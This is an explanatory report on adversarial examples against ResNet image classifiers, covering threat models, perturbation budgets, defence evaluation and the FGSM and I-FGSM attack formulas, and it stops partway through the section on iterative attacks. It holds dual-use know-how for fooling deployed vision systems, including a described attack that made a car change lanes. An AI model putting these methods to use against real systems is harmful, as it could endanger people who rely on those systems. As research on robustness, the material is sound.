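# Adversarial examples against ResNet image classifiers: white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transfer

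## ResNet classifiers and adversarial examples

A residual network, or ResNet, is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a photograph and outputs a label such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Its layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds a learned correction to its input. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) to train networks much deeper than earlier ones.

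An adversarial example is an image changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, while a person still sees the original content. The change is called a perturbation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) described adversarial examples in older kinds of network two years before the first ResNet appeared, and ResNets are also vulnerable to them.

How an attacker makes an adversarial example depends on their access to the classifier. An attacker who has the classifier's internals can use them to calculate a perturbation. An attacker without them can send in images and study the outputs, or can build the perturbation on a different model and then try it on the target model, the one they want to fool. If the perturbation fools the target model, researchers call this transfer.

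### Images, scores and gradients

A standard ResNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a vector of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Image files usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale these values to the range from 0 to 1. This report uses the same scale, so one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004.

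The network turns this vector into one score per class. The usual training collection for a ResNet is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 more for validation, so the network outputs 1,000 scores, or logits. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

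People read pᵢ as the probability that the image belongs to class i, and the label is the class with the largest pᵢ. For example, if a toy model with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for fox and 1 for dog, the softmax converts these to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the label is "cat".

Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class y:

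L = −ln p_y

For the cat above, the loss is −ln 0.84, or 0.17. If a perturbation changed the logits to 2, 3 and 1, the probability of "cat" would fall to 0.24, the loss would rise to 1.41, and the predicted label would become "fox".

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the rate at which the loss would change if each of the 150,528 colour values rose slightly. An entry of 0.5 for a pixel's red value means that raising that value by one 8-bit step adds about 0.5/255, or 0.002, to the loss. This effect is small, but a perturbation can change all 150,528 values at once. Backpropagation, which works backward from the loss through the layers, computes both this gradient and the one used in training. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss while the image stays fixed, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy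 (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation computes the image gradient efficiently, so an attacker who has the weights can obtain it with little computation.

### The residual block

By 2015 the leading ImageNet classifiers had between sixteen and thirty layers, and their accuracy seemed to come from their depth. But adding more layers eventually stopped improving accuracy and then reduced it, which Kaiming He and colleagues call the degradation problem. They trained two "plain" networks, ordinary stacks of convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image), with 18 and 34 layers. The 18-layer network mislabelled 27.94% of the validation images, and the 34-layer network mislabelled 28.54%.

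This result is strange because a 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one must exist. Inserting sixteen layers that copy their input unchanged into the trained 18-layer network would leave its error the same. Overfitting cannot explain the result, since the deeper network also did worse on its own training images. He et al. thought vanishing gradients (gradients that shrink towards zero on the way back through many layers) were also an unlikely cause, because their networks normalised the output of every convolution and the gradients they checked had healthy sizes. Training three times as long did not fix the problem. They concluded that it is hard to train a stack of nonlinear layers to copy its input, but left the reason open.

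Their remedy was to make copying the default. In a residual block, with x now standing for the block's input rather than the whole image, the output is

y = x + F(x)

The skip connection carries x across unchanged, and the residual branch computes F(x) using two or three convolutional layers with learned weights. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push the branch's weights towards zero. After adding x and F(x), the block applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When x and F(x) differ in size, the skip connection either pads x with zeros or multiplies it by a small learned matrix, called a projection.

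Adding skip connections, which required no extra parameters, reversed the ranking of the two networks. The 34-layer version now had the lower error, at 25.03%, while the 18-layer version's error hardly changed, at 27.88%. He et al. also measured the outputs of individual layers in networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. Layers in ResNets generally had smaller outputs than their counterparts in plain networks, and deeper ResNets had smaller outputs still, which is consistent with many blocks each making a modest correction. Adding layers did not always improve accuracy, however. A ResNet with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1% on CIFAR-10 but a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for one with 110 layers, a difference He et al. attributed to overfitting.

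The skip connections also give gradients a direct route back towards the image, a property that attackers later put to use for transfer.

### From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152

The number in a ResNet's name is the number of layers with weights. All five standard versions begin with one convolution and end with one layer that computes the 1,000 logits. The four stages of residual blocks between these layers work on progressively coarser grids of 56 by 56, 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 positions.

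ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use the basic block, whose residual branch has two convolutions with 3 by 3 filters. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 use the bottleneck block, whose residual branch has three convolutions. In the first stage, a 1 by 1 convolution reduces 256 channels (numbers per grid position) to 64, a 3 by 3 convolution processes these 64, and another 1 by 1 convolution restores the 256. The 3 by 3 filters, which need more computation than 1 by 1 filters, so handle only a quarter of the channels. Kaiming He and colleagues chose this design to limit training time. Deeper networks of basic blocks also gained accuracy, but they needed more computation.

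| Model | Block | Blocks per stage | Multiply-adds per image | Error on ImageNet validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | basic | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 billion | 27.88% |
| ResNet-34 | basic | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.6 billion | 25.03% |
| ResNet-50 | bottleneck | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.8 billion | 22.85% |
| ResNet-101 | bottleneck | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 7.6 billion | 21.75% |
| ResNet-152 | bottleneck | 3, 8, 36, 3 | 11.3 billion | 21.43% |

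The errors come from He and colleagues, who averaged the output over ten crops of each image. ResNet-50 is ResNet-34 with every two-layer block replaced by a three-layer one. Its sixteen blocks, plus the first and last layers, make fifty layers. It needs about 6% more computation than ResNet-34 and makes clearly fewer mistakes. A small part of that gain comes from the projections ResNet-50 uses where the data change size; ResNet-34 with projections has an error of 24.52%. ResNet-101 needs twice the computation of ResNet-50 and lowers the error by about one percentage point.

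That balance of computation and accuracy probably helped ResNet-50 become a standard test model, as did habit. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, describe ResNets as the default architecture in many studies and the usual baseline for new designs. Software libraries offer ResNet-50 with its weights already trained, so experimenters don't have to train it themselves. Victoria Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post* that an analysis by the journal *Nature* found the original ResNet paper to be the most cited scientific paper of the century so far. In research on transfer, attackers also use ResNet-50 to generate their adversarial examples. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) do this by default in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review that covers more than a hundred attacks.

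The name "ResNet-50" specifies an architecture but not its weights. Wightman and colleagues compared training recipes for an unmodified ResNet-50 and found ImageNet accuracies from 75.3%, with the original recipe, to 80.4%, with their own longest one. Even the structure can vary slightly. In blocks that shrink the grid, the 2015 design does this in the first 1 by 1 convolution, while the version in the PyTorch library, sometimes labelled V1.5, does it in the 3 by 3 convolution. Two experiments "on ResNet-50" may therefore use networks with quite different weights, and an attack that uses gradients depends on the weights.

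### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to image x, and y for the true label. An image x′ is an adversarial example for f, within a perturbation budget ε (epsilon), if

f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

and if every colour value of x′ still lies between 0 and 1, so that x′ is a valid image. The perturbation is δ = x′ − x, and the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring its size. The first condition excludes images that the classifier gets wrong anyway. Without it an attacker could claim success with no change at all.

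The formula does not mention a human viewer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of classifiers built to resist such attacks, connects the formula to human judgement through the budget. It uses values from the literature that are small enough for the true label to stay the same for every image within the budget. The norm is thus an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one.

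Two norms dominate. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

A budget in this norm lets the attacker alter every colour value in the image, each by up to ε. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Some attacks use a third measure, L0, which counts how many pixels change and ignores by how much.

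L-infinity budgets are usually written as fractions of 255 because the numerator is then the number of 8-bit steps. For an orange-brown pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 40, the table shows the range within which an attacker may set each value.

| Budget ε | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 196 to 204 | 116 to 124 | 36 to 44 |
| 8/255 | 192 to 208 | 112 to 128 | 32 to 48 |
| 16/255 | 184 to 216 | 104 to 136 | 24 to 56 |

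The attacker chooses the three values independently of one another, and does the same for each of the other 50,175 pixels. A value near the end of the scale has less room to change. For example, a red value of 250 can rise only to 255 under any of the three budgets large enough to reach 255.

Different branches of the field use different rows of this table. Croce and colleagues set a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in their benchmark. For transfer attacks on ImageNet images, Wang and colleagues use 16/255, which they describe as common practice. This is about 6% of the full colour range and four times the benchmark's ImageNet budget, so success rates from one branch are a poor guide to those in the other.

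An attacker who has the model's weights can succeed with much smaller budgets. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest bit of each colour value. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained that a classifier has no reason to respond to differences of about this size, because an 8-bit image already discards all detail finer than 1/255.

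An L2 budget works differently, because the attacker can concentrate it or spread it out. RobustBench allows an L2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. The attacker can therefore change every value by 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255, or change a single value by half the colour range. An L2 distance can only be interpreted alongside the image size, since a perturbation that uses the full 4/255 on every colour value of a 224 × 224 image has an L2 length of about 6.1.

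### Untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and success rates

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = t for a particular wrong label t. The difference is large on ImageNet, where any of 999 labels would count as an untargeted success and many of them are closely related. Changing the prediction from one breed of terrier to another is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack may need to change it from a terrier to a fire engine.

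The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target label t. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for three choices of t: a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label to reach, and the hardest. For ImageNet, they estimated the last two from a sample of 100 labels because trying every label would have taken too long.

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that do what the attacker wanted. In the untargeted version that Wang and colleagues use, for a set of N images,

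attack success rate = (number of images with f(x′) ≠ y) / N

If a model mislabels 870 of 1,000 attacked images, the untargeted success rate is 87%. For a targeted attack, the rate counts only the images that the model assigns to the target class, f(x′) = t. A ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 75% to 80% already mislabels some ordinary validation images, and if the experimenter doesn't remove these, an attack that changes nothing will have an untargeted success rate of 20% to 25%.

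Work on defences often reports the reverse measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and for large networks it is out of reach in practice. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have found adversarial examples that theirs missed.

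### The 2013 discovery

People were deliberately evading learned classifiers before the work on deep image classifiers. Spammers, for example, had spent years padding their messages with harmless words to get past filters. Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image classifiers failed on altered pictures that looked unchanged. Later work, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), still credits them with first observing this.

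"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) tested the seemingly safe assumption that a network that labels new photographs well will give the same label to two photographs that differ imperceptibly. Given an image x, a wrong label l and the network's classification function f, the method searches for the smallest perturbation r, in the L2 norm, for which f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid image. Finding the exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so the paper used a standard optimisation method to find an approximate one.

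"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that the attack worked on every image tried, in every network studied. For AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier from 2012, the paper shows randomly chosen photographs that the network labelled correctly before perturbation and "ostrich" afterwards. The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065. If this is the root-mean-square measure used elsewhere in the paper, it corresponds to a change of less than 2 per colour value on a scale of 0 to 255.

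Random noise is far less effective at fooling a network than perturbations computed for it. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, a network still labelled 51% of the digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable to people. Perturbations computed for the network, with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation, reduced its accuracy to zero. The perturbations that fool a network are evidently rare enough for random noise to miss them, even though almost every image has a small one that works.

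The same paper contains the first evidence of transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained small networks on each. For every test image, they computed the smallest perturbation that fooled one network, then tested the other networks on the perturbed images. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, mislabelled 26.2% of them. A network with the same layer sizes, trained on the other half, mislabelled 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size.

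The effect is real but small at a standard deviation of about 0.06. Scaling the same perturbations up to 0.1, which is still modest for a digit image, raised the two error rates sharply, to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size kept the error rate below 3%. Perturbations barely large enough to fool one network often fail on another, but many transfer when made somewhat larger.

These were small networks without convolutions, trained on black-and-white digits, and Szegedy and colleagues had only a preliminary impression that convolutional networks would behave alike. But the experiment separated the effect of not knowing the target model's architecture from that of not having its training data, and found some transfer even when the attacker lacked both. Adversarial examples made for one network fooled another with different layer sizes and no shared training images more often than noise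 did. For one such pair, the rate at the larger perturbation size was 50% in one direction and 22% in the other.

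## What white-box and black-box attackers know

An attacker may lack other information besides the target model's architecture and training data, and a success rate means little unless the experimenter states what the attacker had. Security researchers record these assumptions in a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals (untargeted or targeted), capabilities (mainly the perturbation budget) and knowledge. "White-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients, while a black-box attack works without them.

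### What an attacker may hold

Someone attacking a ResNet may have any of the following:

- the architecture, for example that the target model is a ResNet-50
- the weights
- the image gradient, which follows from the architecture and the weights
- the training data and the training recipe
- the scores that the target model gives to all classes, or to the few most likely ones
- the top label alone
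- knowledge of any defence, such as a filter that cleans up images before classification, and of any random numbers the defence uses

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which describes how to get past seven published defences, has a similar list. It gives a list instead of a definition because earlier work had used "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different assumptions.

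*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) divides the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data D, the input features X, the learning algorithm A and the weights w. An attacker with perfect knowledge has (D, X, A, w). An attacker who knows only the features and the algorithm can collect similar data and train a surrogate, which gives (D̂, X, A, ŵ), where a hat marks a substitute. If the algorithm is also unknown, A becomes Â. For a ResNet, X is the pixels, which every attacker knows. Biggio and Roli doubt that "zero knowledge" is ever literally true, since someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pictures and was trained on pictures of animals.

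### Four kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues sort attacks into four kinds by the access each one needs. All but the white-box attack are black-box attacks.

| Attack | Weights and gradients of the target model | What the attacker sees of the target model before sending the final image |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | everything |
| Score-based | no | class scores for each query |
| Decision-based | no | the top label for each query |
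| Transfer-based | no | nothing; the attacker uses a surrogate's gradients |

White-box attackers use feedback from the target model to improve an image, while many black-box attackers build the image on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. But black-box attackers with query access also get feedback from the target and may never use a surrogate, so this table can't be reduced to a contrast between feedback and transfer.

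Each kind of feedback gives the attacker a different amount of information. One backward pass through a ResNet gives a white-box attacker all 150,528 entries of the gradient. A score query gives 1,000 numbers, and a label query gives one name out of 1,000. Suppose a small change to the cat photograph from the earlier example raises the logit for "fox" from 2 to 2.1. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.844 to 0.834, so an attacker who sees scores learns that the change helped, while an attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" both times. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an early attack of this kind that uses only labels, on the grounds that real attackers have labels more often than probabilities.

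Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found just one designed for this case. They adapted an attack that uses all the scores to work with these partial scores, and improved on the earlier result, but attacks that use only the label still did better. Because the top few scores also reveal the top label, the weaker performance must be due to the methods rather than a lack of information.

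Attackers can also combine transfer with queries, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. They can use a surrogate to find a starting image or promising directions for the queries, or use the target model's answers to improve the surrogate. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) likewise describes current black-box attacks as using transfer, queries or both.

An attacker may own the computer that runs a classifier and still lack its weights, if a secure part of the processor keeps them encrypted. Suya and colleagues give this as the most concrete example of a black-box attacker with unlimited queries.

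### Where the names conflict

Definitions of "black-box" vary. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) reserves the term for attackers who can query the target model and calls those who cannot "blind". *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses it for attackers who make no queries, and describes this as the most realistic setting.

The term "grey-box" is used even more loosely. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, uses it for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, or who has similar training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes an attacker who has the weights but not the training data. For making adversarial examples, that last attacker has white-box access, because computing exact gradients by backpropagation requires only the network, the image and a label.

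*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reaches the same ordering. It describes a "translucent-box" attacker who knows the complete training process but not the resulting weights. A white-box attacker may know less about the training data than a translucent-box attacker, but has strictly more power to generate adversarial examples. It therefore makes sense to ask first whether the attacker has the target model's weights, and to list the attacker's other knowledge separately.

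### Knowing about a defence

A claim of white-box security may rest on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined two defences for ImageNet classifiers. One, Pixel Deflection, replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then removes the noise. The other passes each image through a neural network trained to clean it. The paper on the second defence had acknowledged that its "white-box" attacks were really oblivious, meaning that the attacker is unaware of the defence.

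Athalye and Carlini gave the attacker that knowledge. They ran an unmodified standard gradient attack through the cleaning network and the classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255, smaller than the budgets in the original papers, and every targeted attack succeeded. Accuracy with Pixel Deflection also fell to 0%, although they had to approximate the gradient of the pixel-swapping step. They add that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters.

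### Hard cases

Suppose a company's image-labelling service runs a public ResNet-50, with weights downloaded from a software library, and shows users only the labels. An attacker who knows which weights file the company uses can download the same file, compute gradients locally and submit the resulting adversarial image to the service. This is a white-box attack because the attacker has the target model's exact weights. If the service resizes or compresses images in a way the attacker doesn't know, the attacker has white-box access to the network but not to the whole system.

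An attacker who doesn't know which file the target uses may be able to find out. *Black Box to White Box* (2020) reports experiments in which simple probes, such as particular images from a dataset, revealed the design behind image and text classifiers. For a public ResNet-50, the attacker could also run the same photographs through each downloadable version and compare the answers with the target's. An attacker who picks the right file by luck starts with a black-box attack but produces the same images as in a white-box attack.

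Researchers who attack such a service should name the exact weights, explain how the attacker came to know them, and report the result separately from their transfer results, because the difference is large. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a basic gradient attack built on a ResNet-50 fooled that ResNet-50 with 99.6% of its images, and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with 36.5%. Their average for this attack over thirteen models and defences is 27.7%, which falls to 21.7% when the ResNet-50 itself is excluded.

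Now suppose the company has fine-tuned the public weights by training them further on its own photographs. The type of attack then depends on which layers changed. Companies sometimes replace only the last layer and freeze the others, so the attacker has the exact weights of nearly the whole network. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) defines this kind of access as grey-box, meaning knowledge of the architecture, of some layers' weights, or of both. Such an attacker can compute true gradients for the frozen layers and aim to disrupt their output without seeing the last layer. If fine-tuning has changed every layer, the public model is only a surrogate, though probably a close one, and the attack is a black-box transfer attack. A paper reporting either attack should state the starting weights, which layers changed, how much further training they had, and whether the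 attacker knew the starting point.

An attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights has to train or find a surrogate. Knowing that the target model is a ResNet-50 is not enough to compute its gradients, because training starts from random weights and two runs end with different weights. Such an attack is black-box, with grey-box knowledge. A paper should report whether the surrogate and the target model share a training recipe or only an architecture.

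A black-box attacker may also have some or all of the classifier's training data. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that such an attacker can try to replicate the classifier by training another model on that data. In the 2013 experiment with small digit networks, using the same training images helped the attacker more than using the same layer sizes.

Research on ImageNet usually assumes that the attacker's data overlaps completely with the target model's. Suya and colleagues grade this overlap as none, partial or complete, and they count a downloaded surrogate's training data as the attacker's. Someone who builds examples on an ImageNet ResNet-50 to attack another ImageNet classifier therefore has complete overlap, even if they never use the dataset directly. Most of the transfer attacks in their survey assumed complete overlap. None assumed an attacker with plenty of data that doesn't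 match the target's, which they think is common in practice, for example when someone uses ImageNet to attack a classifier of medical images. Papers should report the overlap in both images and labels, because attacks with less overlap tend to do worse.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) defines its transfer setting as one in which the attacker sends "zero queries to the target during attack generation". This wording would allow a researcher to generate images using ten surrogates with five step sizes each, test all fifty combinations on the target model, and report the best. With 1,000 images, that choice uses 50,000 answers from the target model, which an attacker without query access could not obtain.

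Suya and colleagues define query access as the ability to query the target model before sending the final adversarial input. By that definition, the researcher had query access. They use the term "hybrid attack" for a published attack that picks the most transferable surrogate using the target model's answers, and the term also fits the researcher's attack. Sending the finished images to the target model to measure success does not count as query access, since every transfer experiment has to do that.

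Carlini and colleagues warn that the choice of settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude, and they ask researchers to report all settings and how they chose them. To claim pure transfer, a researcher should choose the settings using other models, then test once on the target. Using a separate set of images to choose the settings is not enough, because the researcher still learns which surrogate suits the target. If the target model guided the choice, the researcher should call the attack a hybrid and report how many combinations they tried and how many queries those took.

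### Why evaluators assume a white-box attacker

White-box tests are the most common way to evaluate defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes this to two factors. White-box tests allow strong attacks, and they are easy to run because new models and defences are typically released openly.

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, either by querying a private copy of the model or by ignoring the weights and using a surrogate. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a given perturbation budget therefore also withstands every black-box attack within it. Carlini and colleagues stress that the reverse does not hold.

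This reasoning applies to the best possible attack in each setting, and the attack an evaluator runs may be much weaker. Thermometer encoding, a defence tested on CIFAR-10, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros and also trained the model on adversarial examples. The encoding changes in jumps, so ordinary gradients are of little use. The inventors' white-box attack left 80% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255, while examples transferred from another model left only 67%. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, this was a sign that the white-box attack was failing for some reason other than the model's robustness, and a better white-box attack brought accuracy down to 30%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this comparison as a routine check. If black-box attacks beat white-box ones, the defence is probably masking its gradients, which means making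 them useless to the attacker without eliminating the adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues more generally that testing a model against any fixed attacker is informative only to the extent that the attacker would find adversarial examples if they existed. Otherwise, the test may only measure how hard they are for that attacker to find.

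Some evaluators want to find rare failures rather than simulate a real attacker. Random testing is bad at this. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An attacker with full access searches for it directly.

Another reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A ResNet's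 weights fit the first condition poorly because replacing them means retraining the network.

### The objection that no such attacker exists

*Divided We Fall* (2025), which proposes a defence, argues that real-world attackers cannot get white-box access, so the white-box setting suits research and testing. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, adds that anyone with unrestricted access to a system would hardly need an elaborate adversarial attack. He also objects that white-box attackers tailor each attack to one defence, which makes defences hard to compare, whereas the same black-box attack can run against almost any system.

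Attackers sometimes have white-box access to deployed systems. If a service runs public ResNet-50 weights, anyone who recognises them has white-box access to its network. Determined attackers can also gain access that seemed out of reach. Brunner describes how researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab attacked Tesla's driver assistance system in 2019. They used previously unknown software flaws to get into the car's operating system, and reverse-engineered the vision software until they found the part that detects lanes. Markers placed on the road then made the car change lanes, potentially into oncoming traffic. Brunner considers it reasonable to assume that similar markers would have fooled other cars with the same software, so one break-in could have enabled many attacks.

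A white-box attack that reduces a model to 0% accuracy shows that adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, but not that an attacker who sees only the predicted label and has a few hundred queries would find one. Djilani and colleagues ran thirteen black-box attacks against eight defences on ImageNet and found that models built to withstand strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box attacks better. They conclude that white-box robustness could serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. This helps in choosing between defended models, but it does not give the success rate of any particular black-box attacker.

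Carlini and colleagues accept that how a defence is evaluated should depend on the paper's purpose. They expect a paper about protecting one spam filter from people who cannot access the model to use a very different evaluation from a paper about the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car's vision system. When the motive is security, they ask that the threat model realistically describe some attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests that when a defence's weights are secret, the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries.

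## How a white-box attacker uses the gradient

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss changes with each colour value in an image. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why moving the colour values only a few 8-bit steps along this gradient can change the predicted label, starting with a model much simpler than a ResNet.

### The linear argument

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each colour value by a fixed weight and adding the products. A perturbation δ then changes the score by

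w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under an L-infinity budget ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every colour value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every colour value with a negative weight. All the products are then positive, and the score rises by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of colour values. An image for a standard ResNet has 150,528 of them. If every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is 4/255, the score rises by 4/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 23.6. In the earlier toy example, "cat" led "fox" by only 2.

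If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the products would cancel, and the typical shift would be ε × m × √n, or about 0.06. Well-chosen signs therefore produce a shift √n times as large as random ones, or about 388 times for this image size, whatever the size of the weights. This explains why random noise was weak in the 2013 experiments. It also fits a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of their adversarial examples, and one trained on images with random noise of the same size still mislabelled 86.2%.

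Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which earlier explanations had blamed on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Their logistic regression model, which is linear apart from a final squashing function, told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. At a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range, the sign perturbation raised the error to 99%. They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because designers choose components that behave almost linearly, such as the ReLU, to make training easier. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), this had become the generally accepted explanation.

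### Where a ResNet departs from the linear picture

A trained ResNet is piecewise linear up to its logits. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and as long as no ReLU switches, the logits change linearly with the colour values. A perturbation that switches some ReLUs moves the image into another region, where the logits are a linear function of the colour values with different weights.

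*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured these regions. In the networks it examined, an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result rules out only the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. A weaker version is still tenable, because an attacker only needs most of the gradient's signs to stay useful along the path.

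The residual block makes it possible to see where the gradient changes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, write the gradient through three successive blocks, from the output z₃ back to the input z₀, as

∂L/∂z₀ = ∂L/∂z₃ × (1 + F₃′) × (1 + F₂′) × (1 + F₁′)

Each 1 comes from a skip connection and each F′ is the derivative of a residual branch. (The formula leaves out the ReLU after each addition.) The 1s are the same for every image, but the F′ terms change as ReLUs in the branches switch on or off. Suppose the terms are single numbers and each F′ is 0.2. The product is then 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73. If a change to the image moves one F′ to −1.5, the product becomes −0.72. If raising a colour value increased the loss before, it now reduces it. A ResNet-50 has sixteen such factors.

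### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as if it were linear over the whole budget. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights in the linear argument with the gradient of the loss at the original image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the true label y, and backpropagates to the image. They keep only the sign of each gradient entry, multiply it by ε, add the result to the image, and clip any value outside the range 0 to 1. For the orange-brown pixel with values 200, 120 and 40, suppose the gradient entries are 0.5, −0.002 and 0.1. With a budget of ε = 4/255, the new values are 204, 116 and 44.

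The green value moves as far as the red one although its gradient entry is 250 times smaller. This is the right choice under an L-infinity budget, because each colour value has its own limit and moving it less than the limit gains nothing. An L2 budget is shared across all the values, so the corresponding attack keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries and scales the whole gradient to length ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wrong label t and subtracts the sign of the gradient, which makes t more likely.

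FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass. With a budget of 0.1, it made a convolutional network mislabel 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images that had been preprocessed to give their values a standard deviation of about 0.5. Enlarging the step helps less than the linear argument suggests, since in a truly linear model the scores would shift in proportion to the step. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) surveys the field and cites an ImageNet experiment in which the error rate on FGSM images stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale.

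### Several steps: I-FGSM and PGD

The iterated form, I-FGSM, which some papers call the basic iterative method, divides the budget into T steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x
xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here "clip" moves each colour value to the nearest value within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 with ε = 16/255, so the attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes.

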